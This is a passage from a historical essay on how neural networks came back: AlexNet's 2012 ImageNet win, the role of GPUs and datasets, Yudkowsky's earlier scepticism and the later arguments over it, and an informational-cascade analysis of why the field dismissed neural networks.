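If $s$ is 0.01, the signal shrinks to about a third of its size at every layer, and after seven layers about 0.0003 of it is left. If $s$ is 0.1, the signal roughly triples at every layer and ends up some 3,000 times too large. Setting $s$ near $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, keeps the signal steady. This calculation leaves out the curve that each unit applies to its sum. The error signal behaves in much the same way as it passes back through the layers. A programmer can set the scale in one line of code, so getting it right did not require days of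 pretraining.

Schmidhuber's group in Lugano had already shown in 2010 that plain backpropagation could train deep networks. Dan Cireşan and colleagues there trained an ordinary network with several hidden layers from random weights, using many distorted copies of the MNIST digits, and set a record error rate of 0.35 percent. Pretraining still helped when labels were scarce. Learning from unlabelled data later returned on a far larger scale in language models, which first learn to predict ordinary text. This stage is also called pretraining, although all the layers now learn together.

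Taylor doubts that history would have gone the same way without the 2006 method, because excitement about it drew in new students. That seems right, since the method gave people a reason to try deep networks again, and they then discovered that they needed little of it.

### Graphics processors and the contests of 2011

Cireşan's group trained its networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed to draw video game scenes. A GPU contains hundreds of small processors that work at the same time. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other calculations. Neural networks suit GPUs because the units in a layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute many of them at once. Hinton and colleagues put the speedup in speech recognition at between ten and a hundred times. According to Understanding AI, Hinton told a thousand machine-learning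 researchers in 2009 to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

In 2011 the Lugano group won a contest for recognising German traffic signs at a neural network conference in California. Its convolutional networks got about 0.5 percent of the signs wrong, while people averaged 1.2 percent. The runner-up, at 1.7 percent, was also a convolutional network, from LeCun's laboratory. The best method of any other kind got almost 4 percent wrong. The same year, Lugano won a contest for reading handwritten Chinese characters and set records on two image collections, NORB, which shows toys, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten categories.

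These were clear victories, yet they led few vision researchers to change their methods. Malik remembers that his field regarded MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets". Traffic signs are flat and standardised, and the contest supplied pictures already cropped around each sign. A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that a network could find a dog on a cluttered sofa. Networks had also done worse than support vector machines on Caltech-101, whose photographs were closer to what the field studied. The traffic-sign contest was held at a neural network conference, which the people who most needed convincing were less likely to attend. The most famous AI success of 2011, the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did not use deep networks.

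Malik told Hinton that to convince vision researchers, he would need results on the real-world datasets they used. The demand was fair, and by then a suitable dataset existed.

### The making of ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who had built Caltech-101, joined Princeton as a professor in January 2007. She had noticed that vision programs improved with larger and more varied image sets, and she decided to collect examples of nearly every kind of object. According to Understanding AI, which draws on her memoir, she started from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words. She removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, which left about 22,000 words for things that could be photographed.

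Li's team first planned to find candidate pictures through web searches and pay students to check them. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection, ImageNet.

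A mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many pictures. In 2009 the main American vision conference accepted her paper, but only for a poster session. These doubts were about the value of data in general, since Li hardly thought about neural networks and wasn't trying to revive them. The field's skepticism about large datasets may have delayed the return of neural networks as much as its skepticism about the networks themselves.

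To attract attention, Li turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then labelled new ones. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. The 2010 winner, which used a support vector machine on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 28.2 percent, according to ImageNet's official results. Another support vector machine won in 2011 with 25.8 percent, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

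### The Toronto entry

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest under the team name SuperVision. Their network, later called AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights. They described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which they presented at NIPS that December.

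Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each held half the units and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five or six days and made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs. Each unit's output rose in a straight line once its input passed a threshold, which was one of the remedies for vanishing gradients. In a smaller test, such units reached the same training error six times faster than units with the older, curved response. At that rate, training the full network with the older units would have taken more than a month.

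The main danger was that the network would memorise its training pictures. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so all the labels together carried 12 million bits, for 60 million weights. By Hinton's reasoning of 2006, the network should have needed pretraining. The group left it out "to simplify our experiments" and used other precautions:

- The program cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from pictures of 256 by 256 and flipped half of them left to right. This gave up to 2,048 versions of each picture. It also varied the colours slightly.
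- In two of the last three layers, the program switched off each unit with probability one half every time it showed the network a picture. A unit could then not rely on particular other units being there, and had to learn something useful in many combinations. At test time all the units stayed on, with their outputs halved to keep the sums at the right level. This technique, called dropout, roughly doubled the number of training steps.

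The convolutional layers contain only about 4 percent of the weights, because each small set of weights is used at every position in the image. Yet removing any one of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points, which the group took as evidence that depth mattered.

### The results of October 2012

In the official ImageNet results table for 2012, SuperVision has an error rate of 15.3 percent and the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, has 26.2 percent. Most accounts quote these two figures, but the winning entry had used extra pictures from the full ImageNet collection. SuperVision's entry using only the pictures the organisers supplied averaged the answers of five networks and had an error rate of 16.4 percent. A single network had an error rate of about 18.2 percent, still 8 percentage points lower than that of ISI, which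 had also combined several classifiers.

Every other team used features that people had designed. The Oxford team, for example, measured the edges and colours in many small patches of each picture, summarised them in more than 100,000 numbers, and trained a support vector machine for each category. Oxford and a French team had error rates of 27.0 and 27.1 percent, both within a percentage point of ISI's. The hand-designed systems were thus close to one another, and their error rates had hardly changed since 2011. SuperVision also won the second task, in which a program had to mark where the object was, with an error rate of 34.2 percent on the supplied data against 50.0 percent for Oxford. According to an analysis by ImageNet, SuperVision beat ISI on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, so a few easy categories can't explain its lead.

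The organisers presented the results at a workshop during the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence. According to the ImageNet programme, the Oxford and ISI teams spoke first and SuperVision last, followed by half an hour of discussion. In their slides, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the training as "entirely supervised", called the older kind of unit "very bad", and summed up the role of data as "More data = good".

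A French vision researcher described the session to Cardon and colleagues, but misremembered the error rates as 17 percent for the network and 27.03 percent for its best rival. In this account, the room was packed, and the leading figures of the field objected that the method would fail at other tasks. Someone asked whether the network would still recognise an object that had moved within the picture. Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, and LeCun answered it for him from the back. Li then asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s. He replied that they were exactly the same, and that they had won all the competitions. Understanding AI also reports that LeCun stood up, and quotes him as calling the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

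Malik, who was also there, recalls that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how widely the result would apply. They asked whether the method would extend to detecting several objects in one scene and whether other groups could reproduce the result. They also raised the old objection that the problem is not convex, and asked what guaranteed that training would find a good minimum. The first two questions were sensible after a single success by one team, and experiments could answer them.

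### How fast vision researchers switched

Malik himself helped answer the question about detection when he, Ross Girshick and two colleagues at Berkeley combined a network like AlexNet with an existing technique for proposing where objects might be. Their system beat the previous best score on PASCAL VOC, the benchmark that detection researchers trusted most, by more than 30 percent in relative terms. They published the result within about a year of the Florence workshop.

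The contest itself changed just as quickly. Most of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly all did.

| Year | Winner's method | Errors with five guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine, hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Support vector machine, hand-designed features | 25.8 |
| 2012 | Convolutional network (SuperVision) | 16.4 (15.3 with extra pictures) |
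| 2013 | Convolutional network (Clarifai) | 11.7 (11.2 with extra pictures) |
| 2014 | Convolutional network (Google) | 6.7 |

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman had expertise in support vector machines, and belonged to the Oxford team that came third with them in the 2012 ImageNet competition, behind a convolutional network. Less than two years later, in 2014, they took second place using convolutional networks of up to 19 layers, with an error rate of 7.3 percent.

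Researchers could switch to neural networks more easily because the Toronto group had published its GPU code. Companies switched too, and within months Google paid 44 million dollars for a company that consisted of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The number of neural network papers at the leading conferences jumped in 2013.

In the epilogue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto group called the vision community's response "impressive". The reprint's prologue dates the leading vision conference's rejection of a paper by LeCun to "four years ago", the same phrase it uses for the 2012 contest. Hinton's story of a rejection "around 2010" and LeCun's angry letter of 2012 are therefore more likely to be about the same paper.

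### What was new in 2012

LeCun's answer to Li was only slightly exaggerated. Convolutional layers, backpropagation and gradient descent all dated from the 1980s or earlier, and LeCun's group had trained networks on shifted and distorted images in the 1990s. Bernhard Mehlig, a physicist who learned about neural networks from 1980s books, told *Physics Today* that when he began to teach the subject he realised "that not much is new".

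Dropout was new, and rectified linear units had only recently become popular. The Toronto group also measured smaller changes. Making the network larger by spreading it over two graphics cards reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, balancing the activity of neighbouring units reduced it by another 1.2, and changing how layers summarised their outputs reduced it by 0.3. These gains add up to less than 3 points, while a single network led the runner-up by 8. Dropout mattered more at the time, but Malik wrote a few years later that it was "not so crucial any more".

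Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. The numbers mostly support this. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5 and twenty times as many training pictures as MNIST provides. It had 630 million connections and was trained on 1.2 million pictures, each used about 90 times. LeCun's 1989 digit reader had 98,442 connections and was trained on 9,840 digits, each used 30 times, which took three days. Measured only by connections processed, training AlexNet took about 2.3 million times as much work and would have taken about 19,000 years on the 1989 workstation.

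Nobody could have run this experiment in the 1990s, however open-minded the field had been. It became practical around 2009, when Li released ImageNet and programmers were learning to use GPUs for general calculations, and the Toronto group ran it in 2012. But smaller experiments had been possible all along, and results on the NORB dataset had suggested in 2004 that convolutional networks would outperform other methods once they had enough examples.

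### Later honours

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton and Hopfield received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. The physics prize was based on Hopfield's memory network and the Boltzmann machine, because both borrow from the physics of magnets and heat. Today's leading networks learn instead by backpropagation, a method based on calculus that has no special connection with physics. Half of that year's chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins.

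The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering went to a wider group. Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield and LeCun shared it with Li, who had made the ImageNet dataset, and with Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had developed the processors.

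## The AI-risk writers who also doubted neural networks

In the 2000s, some people who didn't review machine-learning papers or award grants also doubted neural networks. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had no academic career to protect and freely told AI researchers they were wrong, so no reviewer or funder could have forced him to doubt neural networks.

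### Three claims about neural networks

Yudkowsky set out his view in two blog essays, "The 'Outside the Box' Box" (October 2007) and "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (November 2008). He claimed that resembling the brain proves nothing, that neural networks had been failing for thirty years, and that they were not a new idea. Later readers often conflate these three claims.

He thought people outside AI chose neural networks because they supposedly "work just like the human brain". He contrasted these networks with the controller of a robot that learned to run in about a minute. The controller had about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation. Its builders had copied the neurons from biology and knew how they worked. In another essay, he wrote that networks trained with backpropagation resemble biology about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim".

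The logic is sound, since two things can share one property and differ in everything else, but a resemblance can still be evidence. Brains show that some networks of connected cells can learn to be intelligent, and no one could point to a comparable example for hand-written rules. Yudkowsky answered that the brain's abilities might come from a design shaped by long natural selection, and not at all from its being made of neurons.

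He wrote that neural networks had also been "failing" for thirty years, meaning only that they had not yet produced real AI, and added that he didn't think this fact "licenses any conclusions in particular". He was disputing the argument that neural networks must be the answer because symbolic AI had failed. He believed that symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence, even on "a computer the size of the moon", but said he based this on his own theory of intelligence and not on the number of failed programs.

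He also objected to calling neural networks new. "At least don't tell me it's still the new revolutionary idea in AI", he told enthusiasts, and he blamed the idea's reputation on "a successful marketing campaign thirty goddamned years ago". He was right that the idea was old but wrong about the date, because the publicity he had in mind came after 1986. Thirty years before he wrote, American AI textbooks were leaving neural networks out. The idea's age also did not show whether it would work. When a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, LeCun said it was exactly the same as his models of the 1980s.

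None of this was a prediction that neural networks would fail. Yudkowsky even wrote that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems. He stated his own opinion most plainly in a comment under the 2008 essay: "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

### The history he repeated

Yudkowsky was replying to someone who signed as Marvin Minsky and complained that Yudkowsky had evidently not read *Perceptrons*. The complaint had some merit, because Yudkowsky had told his readers that Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could not learn exclusive-or, and that this stopped neural network research for ten years. Olazaran had refuted this "official" history in the 1990s.

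Yudkowsky also explained why extra layers don't help if each unit's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. If the first layer multiplies the inputs $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$ and the second multiplies the result by $W_2$, then

$$W_2(W_1 x) = (W_2 W_1)\,x,$$

so a single layer with the weights $W_2W_1$ does the same job. This is correct, but Rosenblatt's units had thresholds, and with thresholds one hidden unit is enough for exclusive-or. In the essay Yudkowsky went on to units that aren't linear and said, correctly, that nobody had known how to train them. In his reply to "Minsky" he dropped the distinction and wrote that the proof needed no extension to multilayer perceptrons because "multilayer linear = linear".

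He drew a lesson about AI risk from the same history. By his count, the step from the perceptron in 1957 to backpropagation in 1974 took seventeen years, although it looks so obvious in hindsight that he would have guessed a few hours, or three days at most. He argued that a theory of how to make AI safe might also take surprisingly long, so it made no sense to postpone the work because AI was thirty years away.

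### Where his doubts came from

His doubts were at least ten years old by 2008. In September 1998, on a mailing list for futurists, Emmanuel Charpentier made the case for artificial neural networks. He wrote that they were so simple, and yet so effective at some tasks, that it was easy to predict they would develop memory, analogy, imagination and intuition. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied by setting out the two schools.

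Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, took his foundations from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. He described intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent, specialised processes, arranged in five levels from code up to deliberation. Someone who believes this will expect little from one general learning rule applied to a large, uniform network. Jacob Cannell disputed this view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay for the same community. He argued that the brain is mostly a general-purpose learner, and that this leads to very different predictions about how people will build advanced AI. AlexNet was three years old by then, so Cannell had much better evidence than anyone had in 2008.

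Yudkowsky's other reason was safety. In a 2008 paper on AI risk, he complained that neural networks are opaque and that their users have "no idea" how the networks reach a decision. His nightmare was that researchers would have "mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques" that could produce dangerous AI but not safe AI. He named neural networks as one technique that had grown in power over decades. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he thought they would never amount to anything.

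### How neural networks looked in 2008

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, recalled in 2023 "how astonishingly unimpressive neural nets were in 2008". Branwen thought the basic argument for them was obviously correct, because humans are neural networks, but that success was a very long way off. Even Schmidhuber, who tirelessly promoted his laboratory's work, had little to show beyond wins in handwriting recognition.

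Branwen slightly underrates the networks of the time. Banks had used them to read cheques for more than ten years, and on the NORB toys they had made about half as many errors as a support vector machine. But neither result would have given a person interested in general intelligence reason to think it was near. Another participant in the same discussion looked back at a 2007 lecture in which Hinton showed a deep network that had learned mostly from unlabelled digits, and called it the first qualitative leap in decades. Branwen was unimpressed by much the same evidence, a machine that reads digits.

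A few people had reached more hopeful conclusions at the time. Branwen names one exception to the general error about deep learning's prospects and timing: Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and expected it to reach human level in the mid-2020s. Legg relied partly on the steady growth of computing power, which was a good guide, and partly on discoveries in neuroscience, most of which AI researchers never used. The roboticist Hans Moravec had also extrapolated from computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he forecast "human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028. (Yudkowsky later cited Moravec as having predicted 2010. Moravec's graph marks human equivalence separately for supercomputers and personal computers, which leaves some room for argument.)

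One reader of the 2008 essay objected that the volumes by Rumelhart's group had convinced him in the 1980s that continuous mathematics would work better than logic. As he remembered it, AI researchers of the time didn't learn such mathematics and didn't want to see it in their papers.

These people are easy to find now because they turned out to be right, and Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons. But Legg and Moravec looked at the growth of computing power, which proved more informative than the error rates of 2008.

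### The argument over what he had predicted

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky warned the public about neural networks. He described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" and guessed that something smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs" away, each about as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, compared this with the 2008 essay and asked when, how and why he had changed his mind.

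Yudkowsky has admitted some error, but people disagree about how much. Branwen wrote that Yudkowsky, like nearly everyone else in their circle, got the timing wrong and has said so. The critic Clara Collier wrote in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, that he was highly sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted "that that was a mistake". Getting the timing wrong is a smaller error than backing the wrong method, and neither Branwen nor Collier quotes Yudkowsky's own admission.

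His defenders say that he was mocking bad arguments rather than neural networks themselves, and that the networks of 2007 gave no indication of the modern ones anyway. Individual sentences can fairly be read that way, but a critic who collected his remarks from the period asked whether someone who expected neural networks to succeed would plausibly have written them, and that seems unlikely. One defender suggested that he might have kept quiet about their potential for fear of speeding up dangerous research. The critic replied that he could then have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, which would have hidden the text but let him prove later what he had written. The lack of such proof should lower our opinion of his foresight, since having it would have raised it.

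The absence shouldn't lower it by much, though. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that we think it equally likely that he is a good or a poor forecaster, and that a good one would have left a sealed prediction 20 percent of the time and a poor one 2 percent. Finding none reduces the chance that he is a good forecaster from 50 percent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 45\%.$$

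What he published is better evidence than what he didn't.

### The exchange under MIRI's fundraising post

The dispute resumed in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Bouchard charged that Yudkowsky had moved from symbolic AI to deep learning without ever explaining why, yet had reached the same conclusions about the danger. According to Bouchard, Yudkowsky was still saying around 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was the more likely route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

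Another participant called this "made up, as far as I can tell", and quoted the line about the computer the size of the moon. Bouchard answered that the source was a discussion in a Facebook group, where Yudkowsky had said that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI. In 2023 Bouchard had told the same story more carefully and admitted to remembering the part about symbolic AI less clearly. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, Bouchard added a note to the thread, admitting to having "misremembered some important details" and asking readers to treat the account as unreliable.

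The correction removes the main evidence that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI in the mid-2010s, a claim that already fitted badly with what he wrote in 2008. It doesn't affect the essays, which are still publicly available.

Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI but was giving a personal understanding of Yudkowsky's views, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien argued that any system powerful enough to do what people want from advanced AI would be very hard to make safe, whatever method its builders used, and that deep learning made the problem worse because nobody understands the resulting systems. Sabien compared this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, since anyone can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

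But we know that Stockfish is trying to beat us, because its programmers built it to win. The dispute is about what an AI system will try to do, and that may well depend on how people train it. Collier had argued, for example, that systems trained on human writing might pick up human values. Sabien answered that the book's online supplement deals with this at length.

### Garfinkel's case against deference

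Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, used Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) to argue that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other clever people who had spent a long time on the subject. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it, or because people they respected had adopted it from him. Garfinkel still took the risk seriously and recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments.

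Garfinkel's examples include Yudkowsky's prediction in 1999, when he was about 20, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. Another is his 2001 prediction that his own small team would build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked", said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and gave himself about a 50 percent chance of wanting to correct something.

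Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson is the example that bears most on neural networks. Yudkowsky expected a small team to find a few deep insights and, working in a basement, write a program that could improve itself and soon outgrow the world economy. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning data. Yudkowsky also argued that the design of a mind can't be very long, because the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. The genome's size does limit the length of the design, but not how much experience a brain needs afterwards. The program that trained AlexNet was also short, but it needed 1.2 million labelled photographs.

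Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's scenario owed a lot to "the reigning AI paradigm at the time", which he described as closer to traditional programming than to machine learning. That description fits the symbolic AI of the 1980s better than the field in 2008, when most machine-learning researchers trained their systems on data. If Yudkowsky took the assumption from experts, they were mostly from an earlier generation.

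Branwen replied that the past decade had vindicated Yudkowsky more than Hanson. A few dozen lines of general-purpose code now did the work of whole fields, whereas Hanson had expected many specialised modules. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson had been wrong about this, and also about Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky was right that the code could be simple, but it also needed enormous amounts of computing and data, far too much for a basement, as Hanson had expected.

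Branwen also thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for raising the alarm when almost nobody else did, because many researchers had later moved towards his view. Garfinkel replied that if someone in 2020 had put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 percent, most people would have moved towards that figure after Russia invaded Ukraine, but this would not show that 50 percent had been a sensible estimate. Sabien's claim that the method of building AI was never a crux doesn't fit the 2008 debate well, because a small team can take the world by surprise only if AI needs little computing power, and that depends on the method.

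### Did the outsiders judge for themselves?

Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting neural networks were mostly his own. In the two essays, he relied on evolutionary psychology and his worry about opaque systems. He raised none of the machine-learning researchers' complaints about local minima, hand tuning and error rates on small datasets. He also rejected the symbolic approach, so he wasn't simply siding with the textbook authors.

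He did repeat symbolic AI researchers' account of what Minsky and Papert had proved and how their book affected the field, including its errors. He preferred Bayesian methods for philosophical reasons, though they were also in fashion at machine-learning conferences. Above all, he ran no experiments and cited no test results, so his agreement with the experts is very weak evidence about whether neural networks deserved their reputation. Branwen did judge by results, but he saw the same published results as everyone else.

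The outsiders' doubts are better evidence about the role of gatekeeping. Nobody could refuse Yudkowsky a grant or reject his blog posts for being too favourable to neural networks, yet he doubted neural networks too. Gatekeeping could still have influenced him indirectly. If reviewers and funders had kept neural network researchers from producing more impressive results by 2008, outsiders would have had less reason to change their minds.

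## Was the dismissal herding?

Neither dismissal of neural networks began as herding, but herding helped both continue after the evidence no longer supported them. The people who gave up on networks in the mid-1960s had built them and got stuck. In the late 1990s, support vector machines made fewer errors than ordinary networks. Many of the later doubters, however, had never trained a network, and some relied on theorems that didn't apply to the networks they were rejecting.

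### The cascade model

People can herd without being lazy or timid. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how a line of sensible people can copy a mistake. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to work on neural networks, and that doing so is equally likely to be the better or the worse choice. Each researcher runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and sees the earlier researchers' choices but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the researcher tosses a coin.

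1. The first researcher has only one test to go on, and so chooses correctly with probability 0.7.
2. The second can infer the first one's test result. If the two tests agree, the choice is easy, and if they conflict, the coin decides. Both researchers are right with probability $0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595$ and both are wrong with probability $0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195$. They disagree in the remaining 0.21 of cases.
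3. If both rejected networks, the third researcher does so too, even after a test that favours networks. The second choice may have been a coin toss, so it counts for less than a full test, but the chance that rejection is right is still 57 percent.
4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have rejected networks anyway, and learns nothing from that choice. The same reasoning applies to everyone further down the line.

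If the first two researchers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. The chances of ending in a wrong or a right cascade are therefore

$$\frac{0.195}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.247 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.595}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.753.$$

A thousand researchers who decide in this way are right about 75 percent of the time, hardly better than one researcher alone. But if a hundred of them shared their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 1.6 times in 100,000.

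Scientists publish their reasons, which should make science more like the pooled case, but they often don't publish their failures in full. A student in 1970 could easily learn that two of the three main American groups had left neural networks, but would have had trouble learning how well those groups' machines had worked. Bikhchandani and colleagues think scientific theories can spread by cascade, because even physicists can't check the evidence for every major theory. They expect a theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters. In one version of their model, the best-informed person chooses first and everyone else copies.

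Pooling works this well only if the tests' errors are independent. If a hundred laboratories all try networks on computers that are too small, they will probably all get the same wrong answer, and sharing results will make them more confident in it. A field can therefore be wrong without any herding.

### What each explanation predicts

Shared evidence, herding and gatekeeping predict different things about when people leave a subject and what brings them back.

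| | Shared evidence | Herding | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people leave | After disappointing results | After others leave or a respected figure speaks | After funders or reviewers change their preferences |
| Reasons they give | Specific faults that a new result could remove | Second-hand claims that outlive the facts | The subject doesn't belong here, or nobody will pay for it |
| Views of people who trained networks | As doubtful as everyone else's | More favourable than other people's | Favourable, but these people lack money or places to publish |
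| Speed of reversal | Fast after strong results | Fast, even after modest results | Slow, with outsiders in the lead |

The last row follows from a distinction Bikhchandani and colleagues draw between kinds of conformity. Conformity gets stronger as more people join when a group punishes dissenters, but not in a cascade. People who join a cascade late add no information, so a million people may be relying on the private tests of the first two.

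Gatekeeping can also start a cascade. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper has some reason to think less of it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections has more reason to. Only rejections can cascade this way, because one acceptance ends the process.

| | First dismissal, about 1965–1985 | Second dismissal, about 1998–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| When people left | Widrow's and SRI's groups left by 1967, after failing to train a second layer (shared evidence). Most later doubters entered AI after 1969 (herding possible). | Interest fell as support vector machines beat ordinary networks (shared evidence). |
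| Reasons they gave | In 1965 Nilsson named the missing training method (shared evidence). In 1983 Rich reported only that the approach had failed (herding). | Hand tuning and small datasets (shared evidence). Local minima, after experiments had shown little trouble with them (herding). Reviewers' dislike of the subject (gatekeeping). |
| Views of people who trained networks | Widrow, Nilsson and Rosen gave up, but Rosenblatt did not (mostly shared evidence). | The few who could train convolutional networks mostly favoured them (herding or gatekeeping among the rest). |
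| Speed of reversal | Twelve years from Werbos's thesis to the *Nature* paper, with psychologists and physicists in the lead (gatekeeping). | About two years after the ImageNet result (shared evidence or herding). |

The views of people who trained networks are weaker evidence than they look, because enthusiasts are more likely to spend years learning a difficult technique. That makes it more significant that experienced builders gave up in the 1960s. Critics also didn't need to persuade anyone that the perceptron had serious problems, because Rosenblatt had openly described them himself. According to Olazaran, he wrote in 1962 that a simple perceptron recognised a shape by how much it overlapped with shapes from its training, so if it had learned a square on the left of its grid, it could not recognise the same square on the right. He called the problem of separating a figure from its background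 one of the "most baffling impediments" to further progress.

The change from first-hand to second-hand doubt may have begun inside SRI. Nilsson had tried to train two layers and could say exactly what had gone wrong. Peter Hart joined the group in 1966, as it was moving to symbolic AI. More than twenty years later, he remembered that people by then thought networks were not the most promising approach, and he told Olazaran that the approach had "intellectually run out of esteem". He was describing its reputation, though he may also have known the technical reasons.

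Gatekeeping explains less of the second dismissal than the rejection stories suggest. Independent writers such as Yudkowsky and Branwen also doubted neural networks, and reviewers had no power over them. The leading conferences also changed course within about two years of the ImageNet result, which would be surprising if determined gatekeepers had been keeping networks out. Gatekeeping was stronger in the first dismissal, when ARPA dominated American AI funding.

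### The hardware argument

The doubters' best defence is that computers and datasets were too small for neural networks to work well. Patrick Winston of MIT told Wenz (2017), in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up". He had a stake in this explanation, since his 1977 textbook had ignored connectionism. Nilsson also credited faster computers and large databases for the networks' later success when he spoke to Wenz, but he blamed their decline in the 1960s on the training problem.

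Hooker (2020) makes the argument in more detail in *The Hardware Lottery*. Her title refers to cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An ordinary processor works through instructions largely in sequence and fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel. A large network has millions of weights and does only a little arithmetic with each, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive. Graphics processors suit networks much better. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

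Engineers did try to build special machines for AI long before that. But Hooker points out that ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so a special design could soon fall behind. Developing a new chip typically takes two or three years and costs 30 to 80 million dollars. Several special machines of the 1980s were designed for the logic programs of symbolic AI. Some chips for neural networks followed in the 1990s, but demand was too low to cover the cost of improving them. Graphics processors survived because people bought them to play video games.

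Software also favoured symbolic AI. LISP and Prolog, the main languages of symbolic AI, made it easy to write logical rules but awkward to write neural networks. Good shared tools for neural networks appeared only around 2002.

If Hooker is right, researchers could have run fair tests, reported them honestly and still been wrong about neural networks. One reader of the Understanding AI article went further and argued that the conventional wisdom had been correct. The reader wrote that the parts of AlexNet didn't work well on their own and succeeded only when someone put them together.

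Hardware limits only partly excuse the dismissal. LeCun's group trained a network with multiple layers on a workstation in 1989, so Hooker overstates the case when she writes that training such networks on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". Access to computers also depended on funding. Olazaran writes that the ARPA-funded symbolic AI centres monopolised computing resources in the late 1950s and early 1960s, so some of the hardware disadvantage came from gatekeeping.

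The dismissal was partly due to bad luck. The early neural network machines were analogue, storing their weights as continuous quantities such as the position of a dial. By about 1965, digital computers had overtaken analogue ones for most purposes. Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group had built their machines with a technology that was going out of use for reasons unrelated to learning.

### Beliefs that went beyond the evidence

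Slow computers could justify the view that neural networks didn't work yet, but many people also cited Minsky and Papert's theorems about one-layer networks as proof against multilayer networks, which the theorems couldn't support. Anyone could have found this error without equipment by reading the book carefully or spending a few minutes on the exclusive-or problem.

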